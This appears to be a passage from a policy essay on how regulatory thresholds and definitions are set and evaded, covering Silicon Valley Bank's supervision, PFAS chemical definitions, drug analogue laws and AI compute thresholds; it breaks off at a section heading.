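In July 2018 the Federal Reserve also raised the size at which its large-bank supervisors took over a company, from $50 billion to $100 billion. This delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. About eight people supervised the company before it moved to the large-bank supervisors, and about 20 did afterwards. Scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, while the bank was growing.

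The new rules then took effect in stages. SVB already had $113.8 billion in assets at the end of 2020, but the Federal Reserve used an average over several quarters, so the company did not enter Category IV until June 2021. The liquidity standards applied a year later, and the first stress test would have come in 2024. SVB had tripled in size in two years, and it failed before all the rules for its new size applied.

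### Would SVB have passed the stricter test?

The standard liquidity test compares what a bank could sell quickly with what its customers might withdraw in a bad month.

liquidity coverage ratio = easily sold assets ÷ expected net outflows over 30 days of stress

The full version requires a ratio of 100%. Russo, the chief economist for the Republicans on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, collected two outside estimates of SVB's ratio. One was by Bill Nelson of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, and the other was by Greg Feldberg of Yale. The Federal Reserve's staff made their own estimate from the bank's confidential reports.

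| Estimate | Full test | Reduced test |
|---|---|---|
| Nelson, if expected outflows were $52 billion | 101% | 144% |
| Nelson, if expected outflows were $70 billion | 75% | 107% |
| Feldberg | 75% | |
| Federal Reserve staff, December 2022 | 91% | 103% |
| Federal Reserve staff, February 2023 | 83% | 103% |

SVB would probably have failed the full test and passed the reduced one. By the staff's figures, its full ratio was below 100% at the end of every month from March 2022. Whether the earlier rules would have caught the bank therefore depends largely on whether it would have kept its foreign exposure above $10 billion. The Federal Reserve acknowledged that SVB might have managed its foreign exposure or its size to stay below the old thresholds.

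*Tailoring Liquidity Rules Did Not Cause the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* (Russo 2023) argues that no realistic liquidity ratio would have saved the bank. Feldberg put the expected 30-day outflow at about $71 billion, but customers withdrew or were about to withdraw $142 billion in two days, so the bank would have needed a ratio of 200%. On the second day alone, they tried to withdraw more than the test assumed would leave in a month. The finance scholar Darrell Duffie makes a similar point about SVB and Signature Bank, which failed two days later.

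Russo's second argument is weaker. He modelled the growth of SVB's deposits as a random process, using data since 2001, and found that meeting the full test would have lowered the bank's risk of running out of liquid assets in a stressed quarter by only 0.6 percentage points. But the model put that risk at only 0.7% without the full test, so the requirement would have removed most of it. The model also gave a run as large as the actual one almost no chance of happening, which is a good reason not to rely on it.

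The Federal Reserve argues that the test could have led the bank to act earlier. The bank would have needed about $8 billion more in easily sold assets in December 2022 and $14 billion more by February, and would have had to publish its ratio every quarter. Managers who had to report a shortfall for a year might have raised capital or shortened the maturity of their bonds before customers panicked. This is plausible but hard to prove. The test also misses a risk that mattered here, because it counts long-term Treasury bonds as highly liquid even though they lose value when interest rates rise.

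The other missing requirements would have had mixed effects. Counting the paper losses on bonds available for sale would have cut SVB's main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%, still well above the minimum. Most of the bank's bonds were in another accounting category, whose paper losses neither set of rules counted. A Federal Reserve stress test in 2022 would not have tested the bank against rising interest rates, because its severe scenario assumed that Treasury rates would fall. Tests that the bank designed itself might have worked better, since it would have had to include risks particular to its business.

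The Federal Reserve thought stricter requirements would probably have made Silicon Valley Bank more resilient, but conceded that they "may not have prevented the firm's failure" (quoted in Reg Report, *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023).

### Supervisors who already had the power

A rival explanation is that the rules that did apply were enough, but supervisors failed to use them. Jeremy Newell, a former Federal Reserve lawyer and a fellow at the Bank Policy Institute, argued this before a House subcommittee in a personal capacity. In *Testimony of Jeremy R. Newell* (2023), he said examiners were assertive about compliance procedures and governance but paid too little attention to the risks that sank the bank.

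The Federal Reserve's record gives him considerable support. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. From July 2022 it repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress test, which violated a regulation that already applied to the bank. Supervisors should have demanded immediate action, but they accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational". SVB had also exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, when the old $50 billion threshold was in force and the bank was still below it. In 2022 it dealt with one such breach by changing its assumptions about how long depositors would stay.

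The policy changes are hard to separate from the supervisors' mistakes, although Newell thinks it is wrong to blame the changes. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. A smaller team, used to simpler banks, had also given SVB good ratings, and the new team was reluctant to overturn them so soon. The higher threshold probably did more damage by keeping SVB with the smaller team until 2021 than by sparing it a liquidity test that it might have avoided anyway.

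### Banks that stop just short

SVB grew past the thresholds, but other banks have a reason to stay below them. As a simplified example, suppose a bank with $9.9 billion in assets earns 1% on them each year, and that crossing $10 billion, another Dodd-Frank threshold, adds $10 million a year in costs. Growing to $10.1 billion would add only $2 million in earnings, leaving the bank $8 million a year worse off. Growth raises its profit only beyond $10.9 billion, so the bank should either stay at its current size or jump well past the threshold, for instance by buying a rival with $3 billion in assets.

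In *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) used an event study, which infers expected costs from how share prices react to news, and found that investors expected banks above the thresholds to bear greater net costs. They also found that banks just below the thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly and charged higher rates, so their customers paid part of the cost of a rule that did not yet apply to their bank.

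*Bright Lines*, by Nicoletti, Iselin and Ballew, compared acquisitions by banks approaching $10 billion in assets after Dodd-Frank with those by similar banks before it. Banks in the post-Dodd-Frank group were significantly more likely to buy another bank, paid more for it and chose larger targets. A rule meant to contain the risks of size thus gave some banks a reason to grow quickly.

There is less evidence that banks avoid the higher thresholds. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Federal Reserve's research blog, ran a statistical test at $10 billion but had only anecdotes about companies staying just below $50 billion and $250 billion. Testing the higher thresholds is difficult partly because so few banks are that large. In August 2025, Advisor Perspectives (2025) counted five regional banks within $50 billion of the $250 billion threshold and six more just below $100 billion.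 Some may be avoiding the next category while others may just happen to be that size, and a count on a single date can't distinguish between them.

A bank that keeps its assets at $9.9 billion to stay under a $10 billion threshold really is smaller, so its failure would do somewhat less damage. Economists object mainly that it lends less than it otherwise would. Nvidia's H20 chip, by contrast, was built to fit an export limit but kept the memory speed that buyers wanted.

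Smaller jumps in obligations seem to reduce bunching below size thresholds. In *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring*, Siedlarek and Wang (2026) studied 2016 to 2023 and found less bunching after the Federal Reserve replaced the single step at $50 billion with four categories. The same reform reduced SVB's obligations, but regulators could have kept the steps small and still required more of a $200 billion bank.

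### Raise the lines, index them or lower them

Banks have long asked for thresholds that rise automatically, and Kini complained in 2015 that the $50 billion figure had stayed the same while the economy grew. A bank that crosses a threshold only because prices have risen has not become more dangerous. Research by W. Blake Marsh and Joshua Jacobs at the Kansas City Federal Reserve strengthens the case for automatic increases. They found that mergers drove most of the growth in individual banks' assets before the pandemic, while inflation has played a greater role since.

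But the choice of index makes a large difference. Senator Sherrod Brown said in 2015 that Continental Illinois's $40 billion would have been $90 billion after inflation. Johnson instead compared the bank with the economy, about 1% of which it had represented, and concluded that regulators should pay close attention as a bank's total exposure reached $150 billion. Indexing the threshold to inflation would have been much more cautious than the 2018 law. US prices rose by a little over a third between 2010 and early 2023, so the $50 billion threshold would have risen to about $70 billion, a third of SVB's size when it failed.

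Critics who want to go beyond indexing think regulators rely on size too readily. *How Arbitrary Thresholds Distort Financial Markets* (2026) accepts thresholds that have a clear purpose and match measurable risks, but objects to using asset size as a proxy for complexity or harm without enough evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line*, however, notes that a simple size test is transparent and leaves firms little room to avoid it, but creates "cliff" effects for firms near the threshold.

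Tarullo, who once saw room to raise a threshold, later helped write a paper with Jeremy Stein, another former Federal Reserve governor, that proposed applying the full liquidity test to smaller banks than it now covers, according to American Banker's *Former Fed officials*. He has not necessarily changed his mind, because his doubts in 2015 were mainly about stress tests.

Regulators could also change what a threshold measures instead of changing the number, as Bommasani and colleagues recommended for AI thresholds that go out of date. The Federal Reserve did something similar in 2019, when it added four other measures to total assets, including short-term wholesale funding, a kind of borrowing that can disappear quickly. None of the four was the share of deposits above the insurance limit. SVB crossed the wholesale-funding threshold in December 2022, but the reduced liquidity test this triggered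 would not have applied until about seven months after the bank failed, and SVB could already pass it.

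## What counts as a PFAS chemical

A manufacturer can't remove a fluorine atom from a chemical without making a different chemical, whereas a bank can stay under a size threshold by not growing. Chemists rarely disagree about which atoms a substance contains or how they connect, but they do disagree about which arrangements of atoms should be called PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances).

In PFAS, fluorine has replaced hydrogen on one or more carbon atoms. The carbon-fluorine bond is so strong that many PFAS resist heat, water and grease, and break down extremely slowly in nature. Manufacturers have produced them since the 1940s for products such as rain jackets, non-stick pans and firefighting foam, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026). The two best known, PFOA and PFOS, are toxic and build up in the body, and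 most countries have agreed to restrict them under the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants.

### One fluorinated carbon or two

A carbon atom can bond to four other atoms, so it can hold three fluorines at the end of a chain (a fully fluorinated methyl group, –CF3) or two in the middle (a fully fluorinated methylene group, –CF2–). The OECD's *Reconciling Terminology of the Universe of Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances* (2021) introduced a definition that classes a substance as a PFAS if it contains at least one group of either kind, with no hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine attached to that carbon.

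Earlier definitions were narrower. In 2011, ten scientists led by Robert Buck of the chemical company DuPont proposed one that required a fully fluorinated group at the end of a chain. This excluded molecules with an acid at both ends, whose fluorinated carbons are all in the middle. The OECD's 2018 definition required at least three linked –CF2– units, or two with an oxygen atom between them, which brought in the longer double-ended acids but not very short molecules. The 2021 wording removed both exclusions. Experts from universities, regulators and the chemical industry took part in the work, according to *Scientists' Statement on the Chemical Definition of PFASs* (Sigmund, Venier and colleagues, 2025).

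The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose a narrower definition than the OECD's, although two EPA scientists had co-written the journal article presenting the OECD definition. The agency needed a definition because Congress had ordered it in 2019 to make companies report the PFAS they manufacture or import. The final rule, EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* (2023), covers any substance that contains at least one of three patterns. Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Adopts PFAS Reporting Requirements Applicable to Article Importers and Chemical Manufacturers* gives the patterns as formulas, in which R stands for whatever else is attached.

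| Definition | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | –CF3 or –CF2– | One fully fluorinated carbon |
| EPA, chain | R–CF2–CF(R′)R″ | Two neighbouring saturated carbons, one with at least two fluorines and the other with at least one |
| EPA, ether | R–CF2–O–CF2–R′ | An oxygen atom between two carbons with at least two fluorines each |
| EPA, branch | CF3–C(CF3)R′R″ | Two –CF3 groups on the same carbon |

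A saturated carbon has only single bonds. In the ether pattern, R and R′ must each be fluorine, oxygen or saturated carbon, and in the branch pattern, R′ and R″ must each be fluorine or saturated carbon.

EPA first proposed only the chain pattern, with no hydrogen allowed in any R position, according to AgencyIQ's *The EPA has a new, enforceable definition for PFAS*. It later added the ether pattern, which covers chains in which an oxygen separates every fluorinated carbon from the next. EPA's toxics office defended a narrower definition than the OECD's, arguing that lightly fluorinated substances tend to break down more easily.

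### Five substances

The table applies both definitions to five substances.

| Substance | Use | Fluorinated part | OECD | EPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenX | Helps manufacturers make fluoropolymers | CF3–CF2–CF2–O–CF(CF3)– | PFAS | PFAS |
| Trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) | Ingredient for making other chemicals, and a breakdown product of many | CF3– | PFAS | Outside |
| HFO-1234yf | Refrigerant in car air conditioning | CF3–CF= | PFAS | Outside |
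| Teflon (PTFE), a fluoropolymer | Non-stick coatings, seals, cables | –CF2–CF2–, repeated thousands of times | PFAS | PFAS |
| Fluoxetine (Prozac) | Antidepressant | CF3– on a benzene ring | PFAS | Outside |

GenX and Teflon fit EPA's chain pattern because both have neighbouring fluorinated carbons. TFA doesn't fit, because the carbon next to its –CF3 group carries no fluorine. HFO-1234yf has neighbouring fluorinated carbons, but one has a double bond, and the pattern requires both to be saturated. Fluoxetine doesn't fit either, because its only –CF3 group is attached to a benzene ring.

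EPA's definition is too narrow for a law that aims to stop extremely persistent chemicals from building up in water. Sigmund and colleagues call TFA extremely persistent, and many fluorinated gases, pesticides and medicines turn into it. The refrigerant HFO-1234yf breaks down in the air within weeks, almost entirely into TFA. The two molecules weigh practically the same (114 units each), so if the half-kilogram of refrigerant in a typical car leaks out, it becomes about half a kilogram of TFA. Under EPA's test, the refrigerant counts as less worrying partly because it breaks down, even though the resulting TFA does not.

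If the aim is to protect people from toxic exposure, the OECD's definition is too broad. It covers fluoxetine, which patients take deliberately and whose benefits drug regulators have already weighed against its side effects. Few people think the drug belongs under the same controls as PFOA.

EPA's narrower definition doesn't sort substances simply by how dangerous they are. It covers Teflon but leaves out TFA, even though Teflon's molecules are too large to pass easily into the body's cells and the coating on a pan probably harms almost nobody in normal use. There is still a reason to cover Teflon, because factories have used PFOA and later GenX to make fluoropolymers such as Teflon and have released both chemicals into rivers and the air. A rule that exempts the finished plastic can also remove the pressure to clean up the factory.

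The OECD's definition has gaps too. Replacing one fluorine in TFA with chlorine produces chlorodifluoroacetic acid, which is also very persistent but does not count as a PFAS.

### Millions of substances or about 1,500

By 2023, PubChem, a public chemical database run by the US National Institutes of Health, held more than 7 million structures that met the OECD's definition of PFAS. EPA counted 1,462 substances covered by its final rule, up from 1,364 under the proposal, according to Beveridge & Diamond. People often compare the 7 million with the 1,462, which makes the OECD's definition look about 5,000 times wider than EPA's.

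Most of that difference comes from which chemicals were searched, not from the definitions. PubChem includes molecules that somebody has drawn, predicted or made once in a laboratory. EPA counted only substances on lists of chemicals that companies have reported to it, and if it applied its three patterns to PubChem it would find far more than 1,462. European estimates use a definition close to the OECD's but are much lower than PubChem's count. CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations* estimates that a proposed EU restriction would cover about 14,000 PFAS, while the European Court of Auditors estimates that some 10,000 exist and that industry makes and uses more than 1,400. Sigmund and colleagues put the number in use at several thousand.

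For a law, the number of PFAS on the market matters much more than the millions that fit a broad definition. Both sides can use the larger figure, opponents of broad regulation to argue that the category is absurd and supporters to argue that regulators will never finish assessing PFAS one at a time. It also shows how many candidates a manufacturer could choose from when it needs a replacement.

### Replacing one PFAS with a close relative

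Regulators began with the PFAS they knew most about. In 2006 eight companies, including DuPont, agreed with EPA to stop making PFOA and similar long-chain chemicals by 2015. DuPont replaced PFOA with GenX, which did the same job in the factory. PFOA is an acid with seven fully fluorinated carbons in a row. GenX is also an acid, but it has fewer carbons and an oxygen atom interrupts the chain, so it didn't count as a long-chain chemical under the agreement.

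DuPont had a reasonable case for switching from PFOA to GenX. The human body gets rid of GenX in days, while PFOA stays for years, and shorter exposure ought to mean less harm. EPA reviewed GenX before production and allowed it in 2009 on the condition that DuPont capture 99% of what would otherwise escape. In 2017, people downstream of the company's North Carolina plant learned that GenX was in their drinking water.

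*Alarm sounded over effort to redefine PFAS chemicals* (The New Lede, 2025) recounts that a 2018 draft EPA assessment linked GenX, a replacement for PFOA, to a higher risk of cancer and to damage to the kidneys, blood, immune system and liver. The draft set the safe daily intake at 80 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight, and the final version in 2021 cut it to 3 billionths. In 2024 EPA limited PFOA in drinking water to 4 parts per trillion and GenX to 10, which suggests that GenX was safer than PFOA, but by much less than people had hoped. In 2025 EPA announced that it would rescind the GenX limit.

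Other replacements have had mixed results. 3M replaced PFOS, which has eight fluorinated carbons, with PFBS, which has four. EPA's 2022 advice on drinking water allowed 200 times as much PFBS as GenX, so PFBS seems to be much less toxic than GenX, although it is just as persistent. Some companies had replaced PFOS with PFHxS, which has six fluorinated carbons. PFHxS stays in the body at least as long as PFOS, and the countries in the Stockholm Convention agreed to ban it in 2022, 13 years after they restricted PFOS.

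Campaigners call this pattern "regrettable substitution". Whether it counts as evasion depends on what the companies knew. A company that replaces PFOA with a chemical it expects to be safer is doing what the regulator asked, whereas Nvidia designed the H20 to give Chinese customers as much performance as the export limits allowed. But even when a company doesn't intend evasion, the effect on the rule can be the same. Regulators must show that each new related chemical is harmful before restricting it, and the manufacturer can sell it in the meantime and then switch to another. A law that covers a whole class of similar substances avoids much of this delay, so the definition of the class matters a great deal to makers of fluorinated chemicals.

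### Who wants the exceptions

US states have mostly adopted wording close to the OECD's, and The New Lede counted at least 24 that have done so. According to TURI (2020), a toxics institute at the University of Massachusetts, the defence act that Congress passed in 2019 already used the phrase "at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom" to describe the chemicals that companies had to report to a public pollution inventory. The act separately ordered EPA to collect reports from manufacturers but did not define PFAS in that order, so EPA wrote a narrower definition.

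A few states have adopted or considered narrower definitions. Delaware's 2021 law on PFAS in drinking water requires at least two fully fluorinated carbons and excludes polymers, gases and volatile liquids. Of the five substances in the table, it covers only GenX. In 2025, Indiana lawmakers introduced a bill to redefine PFAS after an earlier, industry-led bill failed. Opponents of a Maine bill that year said it would reduce the number of chemicals that the state's laws cover.

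The American Chemistry Council, which represents US chemical manufacturers, told The New Lede that the OECD's definition was "overly broad" because it covers some medicines, military materials and technologies that people consider essential. It wanted a definition aimed at "compounds of genuine concern". Industry groups have pressed hardest to exclude fluoropolymers and fluorinated gases, and they have good arguments for both. Manufacturers of computer chips and lithium-ion batteries rely on fluoropolymers. Carmakers adopted the fluorinated gas HFO-1234yf largely because the EU had barred refrigerants that warm the climate too much. The gas it replaced traps well over a thousand times as much heat as carbon dioxide. Banning HFO-1234yf could push some carmakers back towards refrigerants that warm the climate more, though carbon dioxide and propane can also work.

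These are arguments about how useful a substance is or how easily a company could replace it. They could justify an exemption, but they are irrelevant to whether HFO-1234yf contains a –CF3 group.

### The dispute over the IUPAC project

In June 2024 the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), which sets the international rules for naming chemicals, began a project to produce its own definition of PFAS. Its notice, *Terminology and Classification of Per- and Poly-Fluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS)* (2025), gave TFA as an example of the confusion. A refrigerant or medicine that degrades into TFA degrades into a PFAS under the European Chemicals Agency's definition but not under EPA's.

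A year later Sigmund and 19 colleagues published their objections in *Environmental Science & Technology Letters*, arguing that the OECD's definition was clear and that nobody had shown it to be flawed. They suspected that "some individuals and organizations" wanted IUPAC's endorsement for a definition that would leave out fluorinated gases, TFA or polymers, and feared that the effort was "politically and/or economically, rather than scientifically, motivated". They worried that regulators might then adopt the weaker definition because a respected scientific body had endorsed it. By mid-July 2025 nearly 300 people from more than 40 countries had signed in support, according to Food Packaging Forum's *Scientists concerned over alternative PFAS definitions* (2025).

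The charge of outside influence was serious, but the published evidence for it was thin. The statement named no company or person and cited no document showing pressure on the project. The American Chemistry Council said it was not involved. But the scientists had some reason to worry about how people would use the result. IUPAC's notice mentioned industry's concerns about a European ban and said its findings were "expected to help national and global regulation and policy decisions".

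Twelve members of the project and IUPAC officers replied that October in *Comment on “Scientists’ Statement on the Chemical Definition of PFASs”* (Wallington, Metrangolo and colleagues, 2025), which called the concerns unfounded. They said they knew of no undue influence, had reached no conclusions, and thought a new definition might include substances that the OECD leaves out. They pointed out that the OECD's exceptions for carbons with hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine attached make its definition less purely structural than its defenders claim. IUPAC would also put any recommendation through peer review and four months of public comment. They objected that the scientists who wrote the statement had given interviews on the day it appeared, which led to what the reply called inflammatory allegations against volunteers.

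Wallington and colleagues also wrote that IUPAC's task groups make no regulatory recommendations. That is true, but it doesn't address the main worry, because a legislature can copy a definition nobody recommended to it, as the EU did with the OECD's definition of an AI system.

People on both sides disclosed professional interests. Five of the 20 scientists who criticised the project had served as paid expert witnesses. Of the 12 who defended it, three were doing contract research related to fluorinated chemicals, and one of those three had also been a paid witness. These interests don't all favour the same definition. Metrangolo's contract research, for instance, concerns detecting and destroying PFAS, a business that would probably gain from a wider definition.

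Sigmund, Venier and colleagues (2025) replied in the same journal with *Rebuttal to “Correspondence on ‘Scientists’ Statement on the Chemical Definition of PFASs’”*. IUPAC projects usually take between one and five years, so the recommendations may not appear until 2029. If the task group keeps its promise to define PFAS by structure alone, it will struggle to exclude polymers or gases as classes, because Teflon and HFO-1234yf contain the same groups of atoms as substances that everyone calls PFAS. It could exclude both TFA and HFO-1234yf by requiring two neighbouring saturated carbons with fluorine, as EPA does in its chain pattern. That would be a valid structural rule, so critics could not reject it merely as unscientific.

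### A chemical's name and a law's reach

Both camps agree that defining PFAS chemically is separate from deciding which ones a law covers. Wallington and colleagues distinguish scientific definitions from regulatory ones. Sigmund and colleagues write that governments may exempt any PFAS they like, ideally with reasons, without changing what counts as one. Canada, for example, uses the OECD's definition but has left fluoropolymers out of its current action. The OECD had advised governments to keep the definition separate from decisions about what to regulate. A 2022 panel of 12 chemicals experts from four countries similarly called the OECD's definition a possible starting place that risk assessors would need to refine for their own goals.

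The distinction also makes fluoxetine (Prozac) a weaker example of overreach than it first appears. The American law behind EPA's reporting rule doesn't apply to medicines, so EPA could have adopted the OECD's definition without requiring anyone to report the drug.

Even though governments can exempt any substance, the definition matters because it decides who has to make the case for a change. Suppose a company invents a new fluorinated gas in 2030. Under a law that covers all PFAS in the OECD's sense, with a list of exempt uses, the company must persuade the regulator to add its gas to the list. Under a law whose definition leaves out gases, the company can start selling, and the regulator has to gather evidence and amend the law to stop it. An exemption also tends to have a stated reason, and often an end date, that journalists and rivals can question, while a substance outside the definition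 doesn't appear in the law at all.

The definition can also affect measurements. EU drinking water law lets governments apply a limit of 0.5 micrograms per litre for "total PFAS". Suppose a town's water contains 0.05 micrograms per litre of various PFAS and 0.9 of TFA. The total is 0.95 if TFA counts, nearly twice the limit, and 0.05 if it doesn't, a tenth of the limit. Sigmund and colleagues add that a narrow definition would hamper cheap tests for all PFAS at once, because these would detect substances that the law no longer covered.

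But the argument for separating definition from scope assumes that legislators will take the time to write exemptions. If a state legislature copies "at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom" into a ban on consumer products and forgets to exempt refrigerants, it bans the refrigerant used in the air conditioning of most new cars. The manufacturers are right that careless drafting does more harm when the definition is broad, and they have reason to doubt that every exemption they need will arrive in time.

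### The European restriction and the American reporting rule

The EU's proposed restriction uses nearly the same definition as the OECD, with some exceptions. National authorities in the Netherlands, Germany, Denmark, Norway and Sweden wrote the proposal and submitted it to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) in 2023, according to AIHA's *European Chemicals Agency Committees Support EU-Wide Regulatory Action on PFAS* (2026). ECHA described it as the most extensive restriction in the EU's history by number of chemicals and range of uses. The proposal leaves out a small group of PFAS that break down completely, exempts the active ingredients of medicines and pesticides, which other laws cover, and allows extra years to find alternatives for many other uses.

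ECHA's 2023 consultation drew more than 5,600 comments, many from companies. In 2025 the five authorities revised their proposal and considered letting some industries, including electronics and energy, keep using PFAS if they controlled their emissions. Manufacturers thus won substantial concessions, but they had to argue for each use with evidence, and the definition did not change.

ECHA's risk committee adopted its final opinion on 2 March 2026, finding existing rules insufficient. It wanted companies that receive exceptions to have plans for managing PFAS at each site, label consumer products and report emissions. The committee that weighs costs and benefits adopted its final opinion on 19 November, almost five and a half years after the process formally began, as Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* notes. That committee supports a ban with justified exceptions. ECHA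 plans to send both opinions to the European Commission by the end of the year, and the Commission will propose a legal text for member states to vote on, according to ECOticias' *La Agencia Europea de Sustancias y Mezclas Químicas (ECHA) respalda la restricción* (2026). Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that the legislation is due in early 2027. Euronews' *Sweden to ban cancer-causing ‘forever chemicals’ sooner than EU* (2026) reports that Sweden announced in July that it would ban PFAS in everyday products before the EU does.

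EPA paired a narrow definition with a very wide scope, roughly the reverse of what the five European authorities did. Its reporting rule applied to anyone who had manufactured or imported PFAS since 2011. It also lacked the usual exemption for articles (finished goods), so it covered importers of electronics, cookware and clothing, according to the law firm Pillsbury. EPA estimated the cost to the private sector at $843 million. A shop that imported waterproof jackets in 2013 would have had to ask its supplier what was in them, and the supplier might not have known.

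EPA postponed the start of reporting twice. In November 2025 it proposed to exempt imported articles, along with impurities, by-products and small quantities made for research. The proposal would not change the three chemical patterns, so 1,462 substances would still count as PFAS, but most of the companies that had complained would no longer have to report them.

Neither approach helps much without enforcement. The European Court of Auditors found in November 2026 that a third of EU member states carry out no controls to enforce existing PFAS restrictions under chemicals law. Manufacturers in those countries have little need to find a molecule outside the definition.

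## Ways of drafting a definition that is harder to evade

A company that wants to stay just outside a definition needs to know exactly where the boundary is and trust that it won't change. Drafters can make the boundary less exact, change it over time or base it on a different measure, but each of these makes the rule less predictable or makes it cover more people by mistake.

In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (2025), Weil, Arnold and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI gave California's working group four criteria for defining which models a law covers. The definition should track the risk, be hard to evade, let a company predict whether the law covers it, and stay accurate as the technology changes. A definition can rarely meet all four, because a company that can predict exactly what the law covers can also plan how to avoid being covered.

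### Clauses against evasion

The shortest way to make a definition harder to evade is to add a sentence that covers anything designed to fall outside it. The Dodd-Frank Act required the CFTC to write one for swaps. Under the agency's 2012 rule, a contract counts as a swap if someone "willfully structured" it to evade the new law, and its label and paperwork don't by themselves determine whether it is a swap. A companion rule made it unlawful to evade the swap rules by operating from abroad.

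The main difficulty is proving willfulness. Businesses routinely choose between products partly on the cost of regulation, and the CFTC accepted that weighing this cost does not by itself prove evasion. It would ask whether the company had a legitimate business purpose and whether there was any deceit. This test protects honest firms, but also much of what McBarnet called creative compliance. In 2012, for example, the energy swaps became futures over a weekend with the CFTC's approval.

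The CFTC apparently brought its first charge under the companion rule in March 2023, against the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, alleging that it had coached valuable American customers to disguise their location and trade through offshore shell companies. Binance agreed to pay $2.7 billion to settle the whole case. Deception like this is fairly easy to recognise, but a similar clause in the chip rules would have been much harder to use against Nvidia, which published the specifications of its A800 and H20.

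A clause against evasion would also work poorly in a law with a compute threshold. If a developer stops training at 9 × 10^25 operations, a regulator would have to prove that it did so to avoid the 10^26 threshold and not to save money. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models below that threshold, and better algorithms could explain why.

### Close relatives, and everything except a list

Drug law offers a clearer example of the problem. In the early 1980s American chemists sold slightly altered versions of banned drugs, each of which was legal until officials listed it. Congress responded in 1986 with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act. It treats a substance as banned if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug on the two strictest lists, and either its effect is similar or the seller claims it is. The Act covers only substances intended for human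 consumption, so sellers began labelling stimulants as "bath salts" and printing "not for human consumption" on the packet.

Chemists have no agreed test for whether two drugs are substantially similar. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado dismissed charges over a drug called alphaethyltryptamine, ruling that the law was too vague to apply to the drug when experts disagreed about its structure. Drug officials then had to list the substance by name, which the law was meant to make unnecessary.

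Stephen McFadden supplied bath salts to a video shop in Virginia. In his case, *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must show either that the defendant knew the law controlled the substance, even if he did not know which substance it was, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he did not know the law covered analogues. The Court thought this requirement reduced any vagueness, since a person who meets it has some warning. But prosecutors must prove a state of mind as well as a chemical resemblance, and a seller who knew neither thing cannot be convicted.

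Structural lists avoid some of this uncertainty. In 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration banned a family of fentanyl variants by specifying which parts of the molecule a chemist might change, and Congress made the ban permanent in 2025. Any competent chemist can apply that definition. But it covers untested variants, some of which may be harmless or medically useful, and it leaves out nitazenes, a different family of powerful opioids that illegal makers have since sold more widely.

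Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 bans the supply of anything that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Listed exceptions include alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food, medicines and drugs that other laws already control. A chemist can't design around this definition, because a substance with no mental effect would have no buyers.

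A Home Office review found in 2018 that the Act had largely ended open sales in shops, though some of the trade had moved to street dealers and use remained a problem among homeless people. The Act's scope was less clear than it looked. The government first expected it to cover "poppers", inhaled chemicals popular in gay clubs, but then accepted its advisers' view that they fell outside it because they affected the brain only indirectly. Two years later, in a case about nitrous oxide, the Court of Appeal held that indirect effects count. In 2017, two trials collapsed over whether nitrous oxide was an exempt medicine, before the Court of Appeal decided that canisters sold for getting high were not exempt.

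The EU's proposed PFAS restriction also bans a broad class and lists exceptions. For AI, the closest thing to an analogue clause was a provision covering models that perform as well as those above the compute threshold, which California dropped from SB 1047. "Performs as well as" would raise the same arguments as "substantially similar", but software is easier to test than drugs because an evaluator can give two models the same tasks without endangering anyone.

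### Letting an authority move the line

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act deals with the same problem by letting the European Commission designate models below the 10^25 threshold. An annex lists the criteria, including model size, training data size, test results and number of users. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. The developer can ask for a reassessment six months after designation.

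The Commission can also change the 10^25 figure or add other benchmarks by a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so.

The Commission does not appear to have used either power. It kept the 10^25 threshold in its July 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, and it could not fine their developers until August 2026. DeepSeek's V3, a leading model trained well below the threshold, would have been an obvious candidate for designation. But designation requires evidence that is mostly held by the developer, and it would have meant a dispute with a foreign company while Brussels was softening the Act. So the European threshold is flexible in law but has so far been as fixed in practice as California's. The California legislature removed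 the Attorney General's power to revise definitions before it passed SB 53.

Weil and colleagues think updating is perhaps the most important part of an AI law, but that legislators tend to leave it out because they fear surprises, overreach and agencies that lack expertise. To prevent overreach, they propose a purpose clause that limits future changes to, for example, models that are the most advanced in some domain or that materially increase a named risk. An agency could then lower a compute threshold to follow the frontier but could not extend the law to ordinary chatbots. They also recommend reviews at fixed intervals, with funding and expert staff for the reviewers.

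Even an active regulator would not always know whether to raise or lower the line. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, one of the first detailed defences of compute lines, pointed out that better algorithms are a reason to lower the line, but that they also let smaller companies reach it, which makes the rule more burdensome and is a reason to raise it. If experience shows that models just above the line are fairly safe, that is another reason to raise it. A regulator who can move the line in either direction will also face lobbying from the companies near it.

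### Covering the company

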